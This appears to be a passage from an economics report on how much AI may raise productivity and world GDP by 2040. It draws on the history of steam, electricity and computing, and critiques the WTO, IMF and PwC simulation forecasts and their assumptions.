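The largest measured gains from electricity came from its users. In 1900, two decades after the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to figures from Paul David quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Electricity's share of factory power rose to just over 50 percent by 1919 and nearly 80 percent by 1929. David and Wright found that manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades.

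Steam-powered factories used shafts and belts to carry power from a central engine to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with electric motors that each drove a group of machines through the old shafts. This saved some energy but didn't change the factory's layout. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials faster, put up lighter single-storey buildings and shut down one section without stopping the rest.

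Owners had good reasons to wait. Replacing a factory that still worked was usually unprofitable, and electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave many firms a reason to build new plants.

Productivity growth rose in 13 of 14 major manufacturing industries, and a surge that broad suggests a common cause. Industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital. Changes in the labor market were another common cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and real hourly wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited the new factories. Crediting electricity with the whole surge would therefore overstate its effect.

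The effect on the whole economy was also smaller than the figures for manufacturing suggest. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76 percent in manufacturing but by about 22 percent in the private economy, or 2 percent a year, and that includes growth from all causes.

Britain electrified its factories later than America but quickly, building most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. But its manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937. David and Wright attribute part of the gap with America to management experience and schooling. This is a reason for caution about world AI forecasts that assume every country will gain as much per user as America.

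### Did computers make their users more productive?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Oliner and Sichel found no real puzzle, because computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to have contributed much through the early 1990s. According to figures by Jorgenson and Stiroh, which David and Wright cite, computing equipment's share of the services of American business equipment rose from at most 1.5 percent in 1979 to 13.8 percent in 1990. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) goes further, arguing that computing's contribution before 1995 was already large by historical standards and that the real paradox was that economists had expected more.

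American labour productivity growth then nearly doubled, from 1.56 percent a year in 1974–95 to 3.06 percent in 1995–2004. IT production and capital deepening account for 0.73 points of the increase. Another 0.77 points came from faster TFP growth outside the IT industries, which rose from 0.13 to 0.90 points a year. Economists disagree about how much of that rise came from using computers.

The case for crediting computers rests on the timing and on studies of individual firms, some of which found large gains where firms had also reorganised. The main evidence against it is that TFP growth outside the IT industries fell to 0.06 points a year between 2004 and 2012, even though businesses kept using computers. Byrne and colleagues also cite research suggesting that errors in measuring trade prices account for about a fifth of the rise in TFP growth after 1995. IT's contribution from 1995 to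 2004 ranges from 1.50 points a year, if computers produced no TFP gains for their users, to 2.40, if they caused all TFP growth outside the IT industries. The true figure is probably well inside that range, since some of the growth must have had other causes.

Arnon's estimate of about 0.2 points of labour productivity growth a year would make AI roughly as important as steam was in 1830–50. The OECD's estimate of 0.4 to 0.9 points is similar to computing's contribution in its slower periods. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 equals computing's direct contribution in its best nine years, and Anthropic's 1.8 exceeds it. Merali's inputs imply about 3.1, as much as American labour productivity growth from all sources in 1995–2004.

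*AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) describes Goldman Sachs's figure as about the same size as the increase in productivity growth that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. For the computer, this is true of the total increase, but only about half of it came directly from IT.

IT still supplied more than a third of American labour productivity growth from 2004 to 2012, so a forecaster whose baseline extends past growth to 2040 is assuming that something will keep contributing as much. If computing's contribution fades and AI only replaces it, growth won't rise, even though AI's contribution is large.

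As a rough benchmark, if AI matched steam's best rate of contribution over the 15 years to 2040, output per hour would be about 6 percent higher than without AI. Matching computing's record would raise it by 12 percent if 2025 resembles 1974, or 19 percent if 2025 resembles 1995 (nine years at 1.50 percentage points a year and six at 0.64). These benchmarks are for the leading economy and exclude total factor productivity gains among the technology's users.

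### How large the producing industries became

The industries producing steam, electricity and computing technology have stayed small compared with the economies they changed. The table compares their size with their cumulative contribution, calculated by compounding the annual figures.

| Producing industry | Size at its height | Contribution to output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, Britain | 6.0% of GDP, 1870–1910 | About 12% over 1830–1910 |
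| IT equipment and software, United States | 4.8% of business output, average for 1996–2004 | About 42% over 1974–2012 |

Both size measures use sales, so the industries' shares of value added were lower. Railways' receipts after running costs such as wages and coal were only 2.7 percent of GDP. The IT figure also leaves government and farming out of the denominator, so it is higher than the industry's share of GDP would be. Byrne and colleagues found that IT producers never reached 7 percent of business output, and in earlier estimates that Crafts reproduces, their share was only 2.5 percent for 1996–2001.

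The IT figure includes communication equipment but not telephone and internet services, which would raise it. The table omits electric utilities because David and Wright's evidence concerns factories' use of power, not power companies' revenue. The comparison therefore rests on two industries, and treating 6 or 7 percent as a ceiling would be risky.

An uplift can't be converted into a sector share by a fixed ratio. IT's cumulative contribution was about nine times its share of output, while the railways' was twice theirs. IT's ratio was higher partly because chip and computer prices fell rapidly.

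Railway sales took about 20 years to grow from 1 to 4 percent of British GDP. At that pace, an AI sector at 0.8 percent of American GDP in 2025 would reach 2 to 3 percent in 2040. Anyone forecasting 10 percent would need to explain why AI companies' share of the economy will grow larger and faster than the railways' did. One possible explanation is that AI companies will sell work that firms now pay employees to do, and wages are a much larger part of GDP than transport or office equipment. Another is that the forecast uses a wider definition of the AI sector. Steam's share would also have been larger if economists had counted engine builders and coal mines along with the railways.

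National shares can mislead in the other direction. American production of computers, communication equipment and chips fell by more than 70 percent as a share of business output after 2000, largely because manufacturing moved abroad. World output still included those goods, so the American decline is a poor basis for projecting a world share.

### Adoption lags

Other countries usually get a new technology later than the country that leads in it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention.

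Records of the first use of a technology are often missing, so economists infer the date from the shape of its growth. A simplified version of their equation is

log of use = b + c × t + d × ln(t − v − D)

where t is the year, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. Use grows fast just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still steep probably got it recently. The term b moves the whole curve up or down and captures how intensively a country uses the technology once it has it.

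*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented since 2000. But developing economies use technologies only 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) had already found that, over two centuries, lags converged between rich and poor countries while intensity of use diverged. Fink and colleagues see signs that intensity is starting to converge for the newest technologies.

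A world forecast needs to account for both the delay in adoption and the intensity of use. In the adoption example with the 2032 midpoint, American GDP was 5.1 percent higher in 2030 and 12.6 percent higher in 2040. If another country followed the same path ten years later, at 53 percent of the intensity, its GDP would be 2.7 percent higher in 2040, compared with 6.7 percent without the delay.

The 15-year average is harder to apply directly to AI because it runs from the date of invention. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put AI's arrival in the average country in 2037, but people almost everywhere could open a chatbot within months. Differences in how intensively countries use AI probably matter more than when it first arrives.

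### The productivity J-curve

Growth was slower after the arrival of electricity and IT than in the decades just before, according to research by Jovanovic and Rousseau cited in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, offer a measurement explanation. To use a new technology well, firms must train staff, redesign processes and develop new products. This work is an investment, but the national accounts record little of it as output. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level while firms are investing, and rises above it once the investments increase production.

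Suppose an economy with fixed labour and equipment can produce 1,000 a year. For three years it uses resources worth 20 a year to reorganise around AI, and each 20 spent raises output by 3 a year from the following year. True TFP never changes, because the economy is only exchanging output today for output later.

| Year | Hidden investment | Return on earlier investment | Measured output | Error in measured TFP level |
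|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 980 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 983 | −2.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 6 | 986 | −2.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 1,009 | +0.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 9 | 1,009 | +0.9% |

The errors for years 2 and 3 include only the missing investment. Once the returns on earlier investment are included, measured TFP is 1.7 percent too low in year 2 and 1.4 percent too low in year 3. In year 4 it appears to jump by 2.3 percent, although nothing has become more efficient. A forecaster who looked only at the first three years would conclude that AI was useless, and one who extrapolated from year 4 would wrongly expect a boom.

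For growth rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula that amounts to

understatement of TFP growth = h × i × (g − c)

where h is hidden investment per dollar of recorded investment in the technology, i is that recorded investment as a share of output, g is its growth rate and c is the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose recorded AI investment is 1 percent of GDP, each dollar comes with another dollar of hidden investment, and investment grows 40 percentage points faster than the stock. Official TFP growth is then 0.4 points a year too low. If investment later grows 10 points slower than the stock, official growth is 0.1 points too high.

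Estimating h is the hard part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices, reasoning that investors pay for a firm's hidden assets as well as its recorded ones. They cite an earlier estimate that each dollar of computer capital is associated with nearly $12 of market value, with a standard error of about $4. But monopoly profits or a share price bubble would also raise market value, and the method would count that increase as productive investment. This is a serious weakness for AI, where share prices already reflect high expectations.

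Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that, after adjusting for hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software, American TFP was 15.9 percent above its official level at the end of 2017, up from 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. The adjustment therefore adds about 0.3 points a year to growth over that period. Labour productivity growth fell by 1.5 points after 2004, so hidden investment doesn't explain most of the slowdown. The gap was still widening after decades of computer use, which suggests that the upward part of the curve can take a very long time to arrive.

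In the 2018 version's estimates for AI, $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for every dollar of recorded AI investment would have been needed to explain that decade's slow GDP growth. The estimated effect of AI was small but growing. Weak productivity figures in the first years of AI use are therefore poor evidence against large later gains, but they aren't evidence for them either, because a technology that never brings large gains can produce the same early figures.

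### How well the comparison fits AI

AI avoids some of the delays that earlier technologies faced. A factory owner switching to electricity had to buy motors and often a new building, whereas an office worker can use AI on an existing computer. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) argues that AI is spreading through nearly all industries at once because the digital infrastructure is already there. The new equipment is mostly in data centres, and users rent it.

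Cost is also a much smaller obstacle for AI than it was for steam. The annual cost of a horsepower of steam in a Lancashire mill fell by about 80 percent between 1830 and 1910. By Korinek and McKelvey's measure, the quality-adjusted price of AI services fell by 94 percent in a single year. Even if benchmarks overstate how much AI improved, its users won't have to wait 60 years for it to become affordable, as many steam users did.

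AI may also speed up research. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered most because it created a new method of invention, which raised technological progress in the long run. He thinks AI could do the same by making research more productive, and the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) also describes AI as a new method of invention. If so, growth accounting for steam engines and computers understates what AI could do, though much of the gain could come after 2040.

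The comparison fits best when it comes to reorganisation. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles a factory that put electric motors on its old shafts. Rented software is easier to replace than a building, so firms could move faster this time. But they still have to decide who checks AI's work, change jobs and retrain staff, and cheaper computing does little to speed that up.

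Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies usually change economies gradually. But he argues that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most fields, the closest precedents would be the Industrial Revolution as a whole and the beginning of farming. Data on computers and railways can't be used to determine whether AI will replace labour that widely by 2040.

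The historical evidence is also limited to three technologies, mostly in the two countries that led in them, and economists chose these cases because they turned out to matter. Studies of adoption lags have a similar bias, since they measure technologies that spread widely enough to leave long records. A forecaster in 1955 might have expected nuclear power to matter as much as electricity. Because the record covers technologies that succeeded, a forecast for AI should also give some weight to the possibility that AI falls short of expectations.

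Even among technologies that raised productivity growth, one is a poor guide to the timing of the next. In 1999, David and Wright saw signs that computing would speed up productivity growth, as electricity had, but warned against using electrification to predict the details. Growth did speed up, but only for about nine years, whereas the surge of the 1920s opened an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

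## Simulating the world economy to 2040

Estimates of task savings and adoption mostly cover one country at a time. A forecast of world output must also account for trade between countries, workers and investment moving between industries, and the price changes that cause those moves. Economists do this with general equilibrium models, which solve for prices, wages, production and trade in all industries and regions together.

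### Two runs of the same model

Modellers start from input–output tables, which record what each industry sells to other industries, to households and abroad. They set the model's parameters so that it reproduces a recent year's figures, then run it forward twice. The baseline run includes expected growth in population, capital and ordinary productivity, and the other run adds AI. The GDP uplift is the difference in GDP between the two runs in the target year.

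Suppose AI lets Indian accounting firms do the same work for 10 percent less. Competition lowers the price of accounting, so costs fall for every firm that buys it, and some foreign clients switch to Indian firms. If demand grows by less than productivity, some accountants move to other industries, and wages adjust until those industries have hired them. Higher returns attract investment, which raises output further. The model solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market.

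Elasticities determine how strong each of these responses is. They are a weak point because modellers often take them from past studies or generalise from a few datasets, as the consulting firm PwC acknowledges in the methodology for its 2025 forecast, *Value in motion*. The other main simulations of the world economy are the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* and *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025).

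| Forecast | What the modellers assume | What the model derives | Effect on world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Productivity gains, tasks moved from workers to AI, growth of the AI industry, cuts in trade costs | Wages, returns to capital, output by industry, trade | 12–13% by 2040 |
| Cerutti and colleagues | TFP gains by region and industry | Investment, inflation, exchange rates, trade | 1.3% to nearly 4% after ten years |
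| PwC | Productivity gain from adopting AI, new tasks per automated task, a reduced baseline | Output by industry and region | 1, 8 or 15 percentage points by 2035 |

These calculations do not test their assumptions. If the productivity gains entered into a model are double what they should be, the GDP gain it projects will be roughly double as well.

### What goes into the WTO simulations

The productivity input comes from Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, which compounds to 10.7 percent over 15 years. The WTO's presentation of the simulations, *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026), explains how the modellers adapted this American figure to other countries. They varied it by occupation, using an index of exposure to AI, and converted the occupational estimates to industry estimates with employment data from the International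 Labour Organization. They then adjusted for each country's digital infrastructure. A country with many farmers and poor internet access therefore gets a smaller productivity gain.

The model also moves about 3 percent of low-skilled workers' tasks to AI, and 7 to 9 percent of medium- and high-skilled workers' tasks.

Cuts in trade costs are a separate input. The WTO modellers assume that AI reduces the burden of trade paperwork by 30 percent, translation costs by 25.5 percent and logistics costs by 19.5 percent. They also assume that commercial disputes take 5 percent less time and that better shipping routes save 5.3 percent of fuel. The fuel figure comes from a case study of one Hyundai system. The paperwork, translation and logistics figures come from a survey of 158 businesses that the WTO ran with the International Chamber of Commerce in March 2025. Only 49 percent of those businesses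 were using AI, so many of the answers were guesses from businesses that had not tried it.

The trade forecast depends heavily on which channels the modellers include. In the simulations, world trade in 2040 is 34 to 37 percent higher than it would be without AI advances, and the WTO attributes about half of that to lower trade costs. The rest comes from AI services, which countries trade heavily, and from productivity gains that are largest in industries that export. A year earlier, the WTO had projected an increase in trade of only 14 percent by 2040, using a model without the extra cuts in trade costs or the fast-growing AI industry.

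The range of 12 to 13 percent for GDP is also much narrower than the real uncertainty. The scenarios differ in which workers and countries gain most, but they all start from Aghion and Bunel's central estimate. Aghion and Bunel's plausible range was 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Scaling the GDP result in proportion to that range would give roughly 1 to 22 percent. This is crude, because the cuts in trade costs wouldn't change, but it is a better guide to the uncertainty than the published range.

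### Who gains in the WTO scenarios

In the "tech divergence" scenario, high-skilled workers have the largest productivity gains, and poor digital infrastructure holds some countries back. In "policy catch-up", medium-skilled workers have the largest gains, and lagging countries close half of their infrastructure gap. The other two scenarios each add one change to "policy catch-up". In "tech catch-up", productivity in AI-assisted tasks moves towards the level of the best-performing region. In "AI catch-up", lagging countries' own AI industries improve. The table gives the percentage increases by 2040.

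| Scenario | Low-income GDP | Middle-income GDP | High-income GDP | World GDP | World trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech divergence | 7.6 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 33.7 |
| Policy catch-up | 11.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 35.5 |
| Tech catch-up | 15.3 | About 14 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 36.7 |
| AI catch-up | 11.0 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 35.6 |

The low-income countries' gain doubles between the first and third rows, but this adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the world total, because these countries make up about 1.5 percent of world GDP in the data that Cerutti and colleagues use. Large errors about the poorest countries therefore do little harm to a forecast of world GDP, but they matter for a forecast of living standards.

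High-income countries gain less in the policy catch-up scenario than in the divergence scenario, even though their infrastructure is no worse. This is probably because the catch-up scenario also shifts the largest productivity gains from high-skilled to medium-skilled workers, and high-income countries employ more high-skilled workers. Comparing the two scenarios therefore can't isolate the effect of better infrastructure.

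Improving a country's own AI industry adds almost nothing to its GDP in the model. The WTO says this is because countries can import AI services easily and the AI industry is small compared with the industries that use it. This result would be less reliable if AI exporters could charge far more than their costs. Importing countries would still produce more, but they would pay part of the gain to foreign suppliers.

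### The AI industry's share of output

These simulations include an AI industry, unlike most forecasts of the uplift. The WTO modellers added an "AI services" sector that trains and runs AI models and sells its services to other industries at home and abroad. The sector reaches about 2 percent of total output by 2040.

Output here appears to mean sales. If AI services have the same ratio of value added to sales as the average industry, the sector would also make up about 2 percent of GDP. The sector is defined fairly narrowly and excludes the data centre services, chips and electricity that it buys from other industries. Including data centres and chipmaking would give a larger share. In 2040, world production of electronic equipment is 36 to 39 percent higher than in the baseline, and electricity production is 17 to 19 percent higher, which gives a rough indication of the effects on suppliers.

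The 2 percent share depends mostly on how fast AI services are assumed to grow. The modellers assume 26 percent a year, a rate taken from the market research firm Statista. At that rate, the sector becomes 32 times as large over 15 years. They also tested 38 percent, from the United Nations' trade and development agency, which would make it 125 times as large. Starting from the same size, AI services would then reach a share of nearly 8 percent, if the rest of the economy grew about as fast as it does in the 26 percent case.

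Recent growth has been far above either rate. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in 2025, equal to nearly four years of growth at 26 percent. Such growth can't last for 15 years, but it suggests that the central assumption is low for the late 2020s.

Faster growth of AI services also reverses some of the results for workers. When AI services grow by 26 percent a year, real wages rise for every skill group, and employment rises by 3 to 4 percent for low-skilled workers and 1 to 2 percent for the others. At 38 percent, AI replaces more of the work of medium- and high-skilled people, and their wages and employment fall. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the simulations, notes that the effects on income distribution also depend on how much workers, capital and AI complement each other in production.

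### The IMF model

Cerutti and colleagues use a model in which households and firms look ahead when they save and invest. Each region has a tradable, a non-tradable and an "AI-intensive" sector. The AI-intensive sector consists of traded industries, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, in which many jobs are exposed to AI. It makes up 16.3 percent of American GDP, but most of its industries use AI rather than produce it, so this figure doesn't measure the size of the AI industry.

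The TFP gain for sector j in region i is

gain = benchmark × (Pᵢ × Eᵢⱼ) / (P_b × E_b) × Aᵢ

where P is a region's preparedness for AI, E is the share of jobs highly exposed to it, A is access to AI technology, and b marks the benchmark country. Preparedness covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The benchmark is a simulated gain for Britain of 1.3 or 3.4 percent over ten years, which becomes 1.5 or 4.3 percent for the United States.

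In the non-tradable sector, for example, the United States has an exposure of 0.67 and a preparedness of 0.77. Low-income countries have 0.47 and 0.35. Multiplying each pair gives 0.52 and 0.16, so low-income countries' non-tradable sector gets a bit less than a third of the American productivity gain. Multiplying the indices assumes that a country with half the preparedness gets half the gain from the same exposure. This is a strong assumption, and there is little evidence yet for or against it.

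With the larger benchmark, GDP after ten years is 5.4 percent higher in the United States, 4.4 percent in the European Union and Switzerland, 3.5 percent in China and 2.7 percent in low-income countries. China is well prepared but has a large manufacturing sector, where relatively few jobs are exposed to AI. Cerutti and colleagues point out that the estimate may understate China's gain, because AI could also improve robots and other machines. With the smaller benchmark, these figures are about a third as large.

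Low-income countries' GDP thus rises half as much as America's, even though their productivity rises only a fifth to two fifths as much, depending on the sector. Trade probably explains much of the difference. As America and other rich countries become more productive, poorer countries can buy goods from them more cheaply, including equipment for investment.

The dollar falls slightly in real terms in this model, whereas economists normally expect a country's currency to gain value when its export industries become more productive. It falls because America's advantage is largest in services that it doesn't trade, such as health care and education, which become cheaper relative to the same services elsewhere. In forecasts that convert currencies at market rates, America's share of world GDP would therefore rise by less than its output.

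In one further scenario, export restrictions or shortages halve the productivity gains in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China, and America's GDP gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. In another, poorer countries become as prepared as the best performers among their peers, and the gap narrows but doesn't close. Low-income countries gain the most in the WTO's tech catch-up scenario, by contrast, because it assumes that their productivity in AI-assisted tasks approaches the best in the world. The assumptions in both models therefore largely determine whether AI narrows or widens the gap between countries.

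*AI meets trade*, by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, also finds wide differences between countries. In the central scenario of its model, which includes international trade, AI raises annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points across OECD and G20 countries over the next decade.

### PwC's 15 percentage points

PwC uses GTAP, a standard model of world trade whose database also underlies PwC's earlier forecast for 2030. The 2025 forecast has three scenarios, which differ in how responsibly companies use AI and how far countries cooperate. In the best scenario, adopting AI raises productivity by 33 percent, and people gain 12 new tasks for every 10 that AI takes over. In the middle scenario, productivity rises by 17 percent and people gain 10 new tasks for every 10 lost. In the worst, it rises by 1 percent and they gain 8.

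PwC reports gains in world output of 15, 8 and 1 percentage points by 2035, almost exactly in proportion to the productivity gains it assumes. The 14-point difference between the highest and lowest figures, which it attributes to trust and good governance, therefore mostly reflects an assumption about how much they raise the productivity gain from adoption. The assumed 33 percent productivity gain is also far above the 1.4 percent that executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect at their own firms over three years.

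A separate model of individual companies determines how fast adoption spreads. The modellers rated the strength of the links between factors such as public trust and AI investment from "extra small" to "extra large", with each size twice the one before. This is a reasonable way to organise expert opinion, but the resulting adoption rates have little basis in data.

The baseline also needs care, because PwC takes a standard growth projection and cuts growth by 20 percent to remove the AI progress it assumes the projection already contains. PwC is right to remove this progress, but the 20 percent comes from literature published in 2011, long before generative AI. If the original projection has growth of 2.5 percent a year, GDP rises by 34 percent between 2023 and 2035, and the cut removes almost 7 percentage points. Nearly half of the 15 points that AI adds in PwC's best scenario would then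 only restore growth that an ordinary forecast already includes. Adjusting an official growth forecast for AI would therefore mean adding about 8 points in the best scenario and subtracting about 6 in the worst.

PwC also lowers the baseline by 6.8 percent for climate damage, based on a 2024 paper that *Nature* has since retracted. PwC argues that this doesn't affect the differences between scenarios. But the scenarios also differ in climate policy, so comparing their total GDP doesn't isolate AI's effect.

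PwC measures growth relative to 2023, so its 15 points appear to be extra cumulative growth since then, not a 15 percent increase in 2035 GDP. If 2023 GDP is set to 100 and the reduced baseline grows by 20 percent by 2035, the extra 15 points raise 2035 GDP from 120 to 135, or by 12.5 percent. This reading fits PwC's statement that the gain would add about one percentage point to annual growth.

In PwC's best scenario, real earnings could be 13 to 15 percent above the baseline in Asia-Pacific and Western Europe, and 6 to 10 percent above it in Africa and Latin America.

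### How much comes from the productivity input

In the high scenario of the IMF simulations, world total factor productivity rises by 2.4 percent and GDP by nearly 4 percent. The productivity input therefore accounts for about 60 percent of the GDP gain, and the model's responses to it account for the rest.

Investment can explain almost all of that addition. Once capital has caught up with output, dividing the TFP gain of 2.4 percent by labour's 64 percent share of income gives an uplift of 3.8 percent. In the low scenario, the same calculation turns a TFP gain of 0.8 percent into an uplift of 1.25 percent, compared with 1.3 percent in the model. Trade affects how the gain is divided between countries, but it seems to add little to the world total.

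For the WTO simulations, the split has to come from wages and returns to capital. In the tech divergence scenario, the return on a unit of capital rises by 17.6 percent and the average wage by about 4.1 percent. Taking both as adjusted for inflation, the economy can afford these increases only because it gets more from the same labour and capital. Weighting them by shares of income gives the size of that improvement:

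0.64 × 4.1 + 0.36 × 17.6 = 9.0 percent

GDP rises by 12.0 percent, so about 3 points are left to explain. Employment growth of around 2 percent accounts for 1.3 points, and additional capital accounts for the other 1.7.

The 9 points include gains from cheaper trade. Suppose trade equals a quarter of world GDP, and lower costs account for half of the extra trade, a rise of about 17 percent. If each 1 percent cut in costs raises trade by 4 percent, costs have fallen by about 4 percent, which saves about 1 percent of GDP. If each 1 percent cut raises trade by only 1.5 percent, the figure Cerutti and colleagues use for most goods, costs must have fallen by 11 percent, which saves nearly 3 percent of GDP.

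| Source of the gain in world GDP, in percentage points | IMF, low | IMF, high | WTO, tech divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI productivity | 0.8 | 2.4 | About 6–8 |
| Cheaper trade from AI | None assumed | None assumed | About 1–3 |
| More capital, employment and other responses | 0.5 | About 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 1.3 | Nearly 4 | 12 |

The WTO column is approximate. If labour earns only 55 percent of income, for example, productivity and cheaper trade together account for 10 points instead of 9. Under either labour share, at least three quarters of the gain comes from the modellers' inputs. The WTO's result is 12 percent rather than 4 mainly because the WTO assumes much larger productivity gains, adds cuts in trade costs and counts 15 years instead of ten. Differences in how the two models work explain little of the gap.

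The models differ in how they treat saving. The WTO model solves one year at a time with a fixed savings rate, so households don't save more when capital earns a higher return. The modellers acknowledge that if households did, the capital stock would grow more and its return would rise less. GDP in 2040 would probably be somewhat higher.

### What the models leave out

The IMF model has no unemployment, and workers can change industries freely, so wages even out across industries. Cerutti and colleagues recognise that this could matter if AI takes over whole occupations. They accepted a simpler representation of industries so that they could model saving, investment and economic policy in detail. Their paper also does not cover the effects on inequality within countries.

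The effect of unemployment on a forecast for 2040 depends on how quickly workers lose their jobs. If 5 percent of workers lost their jobs evenly over 15 years and each took a year to find another, about 0.3 percent of the workforce would be out of work for this reason at any time. If the same losses came within three years, the figure would be 1.7 percent during that period. By 2040, most of those people would have found new jobs unless the losses came late.

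The IMF model includes market power but holds it fixed. Firms in the AI-intensive sector charge 25 percent more than their costs, on the assumption that a few winners dominate such markets. The modellers report that other markups give similar results. But AI never changes the markup, so the model can't represent a few AI companies gradually gaining the power to raise prices. The WTO discusses that risk at length but doesn't include it in its simulations.

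None of the three forecasts accounts for AI speeding up research, so they may be too low. The WTO's omission comes from Aghion and Bunel. Cerutti and colleagues' forecast could instead be too high because, as they note, their simulations don't include an early productivity slowdown like the one that followed the arrival of electricity.

Most of these models also represent AI as a productivity increase set outside the model. According to a UN session description, the World Bank has developed a model that instead treats AI as a change in how hardware and software produce output, and simulates adoption over time when budgets are limited. This should make it easier to study countries where the obstacle is the cost of equipment rather than the mix of jobs.

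Sudden jumps in what AI can do are the hardest omission to fix. PwC explains that equilibrium models assume smooth adjustment and handle structural breaks, such as economic crises, poorly. Their elasticities come from periods when prices and technology changed slowly, and their input–output tables may be several years old. If AI became able to do most office work within two or three years, modellers would have no past data on how easily firms replace people with AI on that scale. Raising the productivity input would not solve this, because industries would also respond to each other differently.

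## How falling prices, bottlenecks and investment change the AI sector's share

The WTO modellers' AI services sector reaches 2 percent of output by 2040 because they assumed how fast it would grow. Forecasting that growth instead requires estimating how buyers will respond as AI gets cheaper. An industry's share of GDP depends on both its price and its quantity, and technical progress usually raises the quantity by lowering the price. If the price falls faster than use grows, the sector shrinks relative to the economy even as its products improve.

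### The spending-share formula

Suppose buyers spend a share s of their budget on AI, and the price of AI relative to everything else falls to a fraction p of its old level. With a constant elasticity of substitution σ, the amount of AI they buy relative to other things is multiplied by p^(−σ). Multiplying that by the price gives the change in relative spending, p^(1−σ), so the new share is

s′ = s × p^(1−σ) / (s × p^(1−σ) + 1 − s)

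The table starts from a share of 2 percent and cuts the price by 90 percent.

| Elasticity | Relative quantity | Relative spending | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 0.6% |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged | 2% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 6% |

With the same technical progress, the sector is nearly ten times larger in the last row than in the first. A second 90 percent price cut would widen the range to between 0.2 and 17 percent.

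At the pace Korinek and McKelvey measured, the quality-adjusted price of AI services falls 90 percent in about ten months. If that continued for 15 years with a constant elasticity, AI's share of GDP would go to almost zero or almost 100 percent unless the elasticity were very close to one. No constant elasticity can therefore describe the whole period. The elasticity is more likely to be high while cheaper AI keeps opening up new uses, and lower once people have most of the AI they want.

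### What evidence could identify the elasticity

Usage data alone can't settle whether the elasticity is above or below one, because demand also grows for reasons other than price. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the output of AI services rose about 39-fold in a year when the adjusted price fell to a sixteenth. If lower prices caused all of that growth, the elasticity is 1.3 (ln 39 / ln 16). But many people would have started using AI that year anyway, as they heard about it or their employers allowed it. If demand would have doubled at unchanged prices, the elasticity is about 1.1, and if it would have tripled, 0.9.

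Better evidence would come from price changes unrelated to demand, such as a discount that an AI company gives to randomly chosen customers. Researchers would have to track each customer's total spending on AI, because some customers would simply switch to the discounted model from another one. Such switching shows how closely models compete, which matters little for the sector's share. The study would also have to run for several years, since firms need time to reorganise work around cheaper AI.

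Computing is the best available precedent. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tracks the income that computers earn for their owners as a share of value added in American private business. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously throughout. Jones and Tonetti take the decline as evidence of an elasticity below one.

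In Jones and Tonetti's framework, capital's share falls when machines get better at tasks they already do and rises when they take over tasks from people. Computers' share of GDP seems to have risen while firms were finding new work for them and fallen afterwards. AI's share could rise for longer, because the wages for the tasks it might take over are a much larger part of GDP.

Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to higher wages by automating tasks as well as by changing how much of each task they buy. Their own model sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. This elasticity measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, so a low value doesn't rule out AI replacing people completely within a task.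 For example, an AI translator can fully replace a human translator even though it can't do the printer's work.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed that services with little productivity growth become steadily more expensive. A nurse may care for about as many patients as one did decades ago, but hospitals have to raise nurses' pay to keep them from leaving for industries where productivity and wages have grown. If people buy almost as much nursing when its price rises, it takes up a growing share of their spending.

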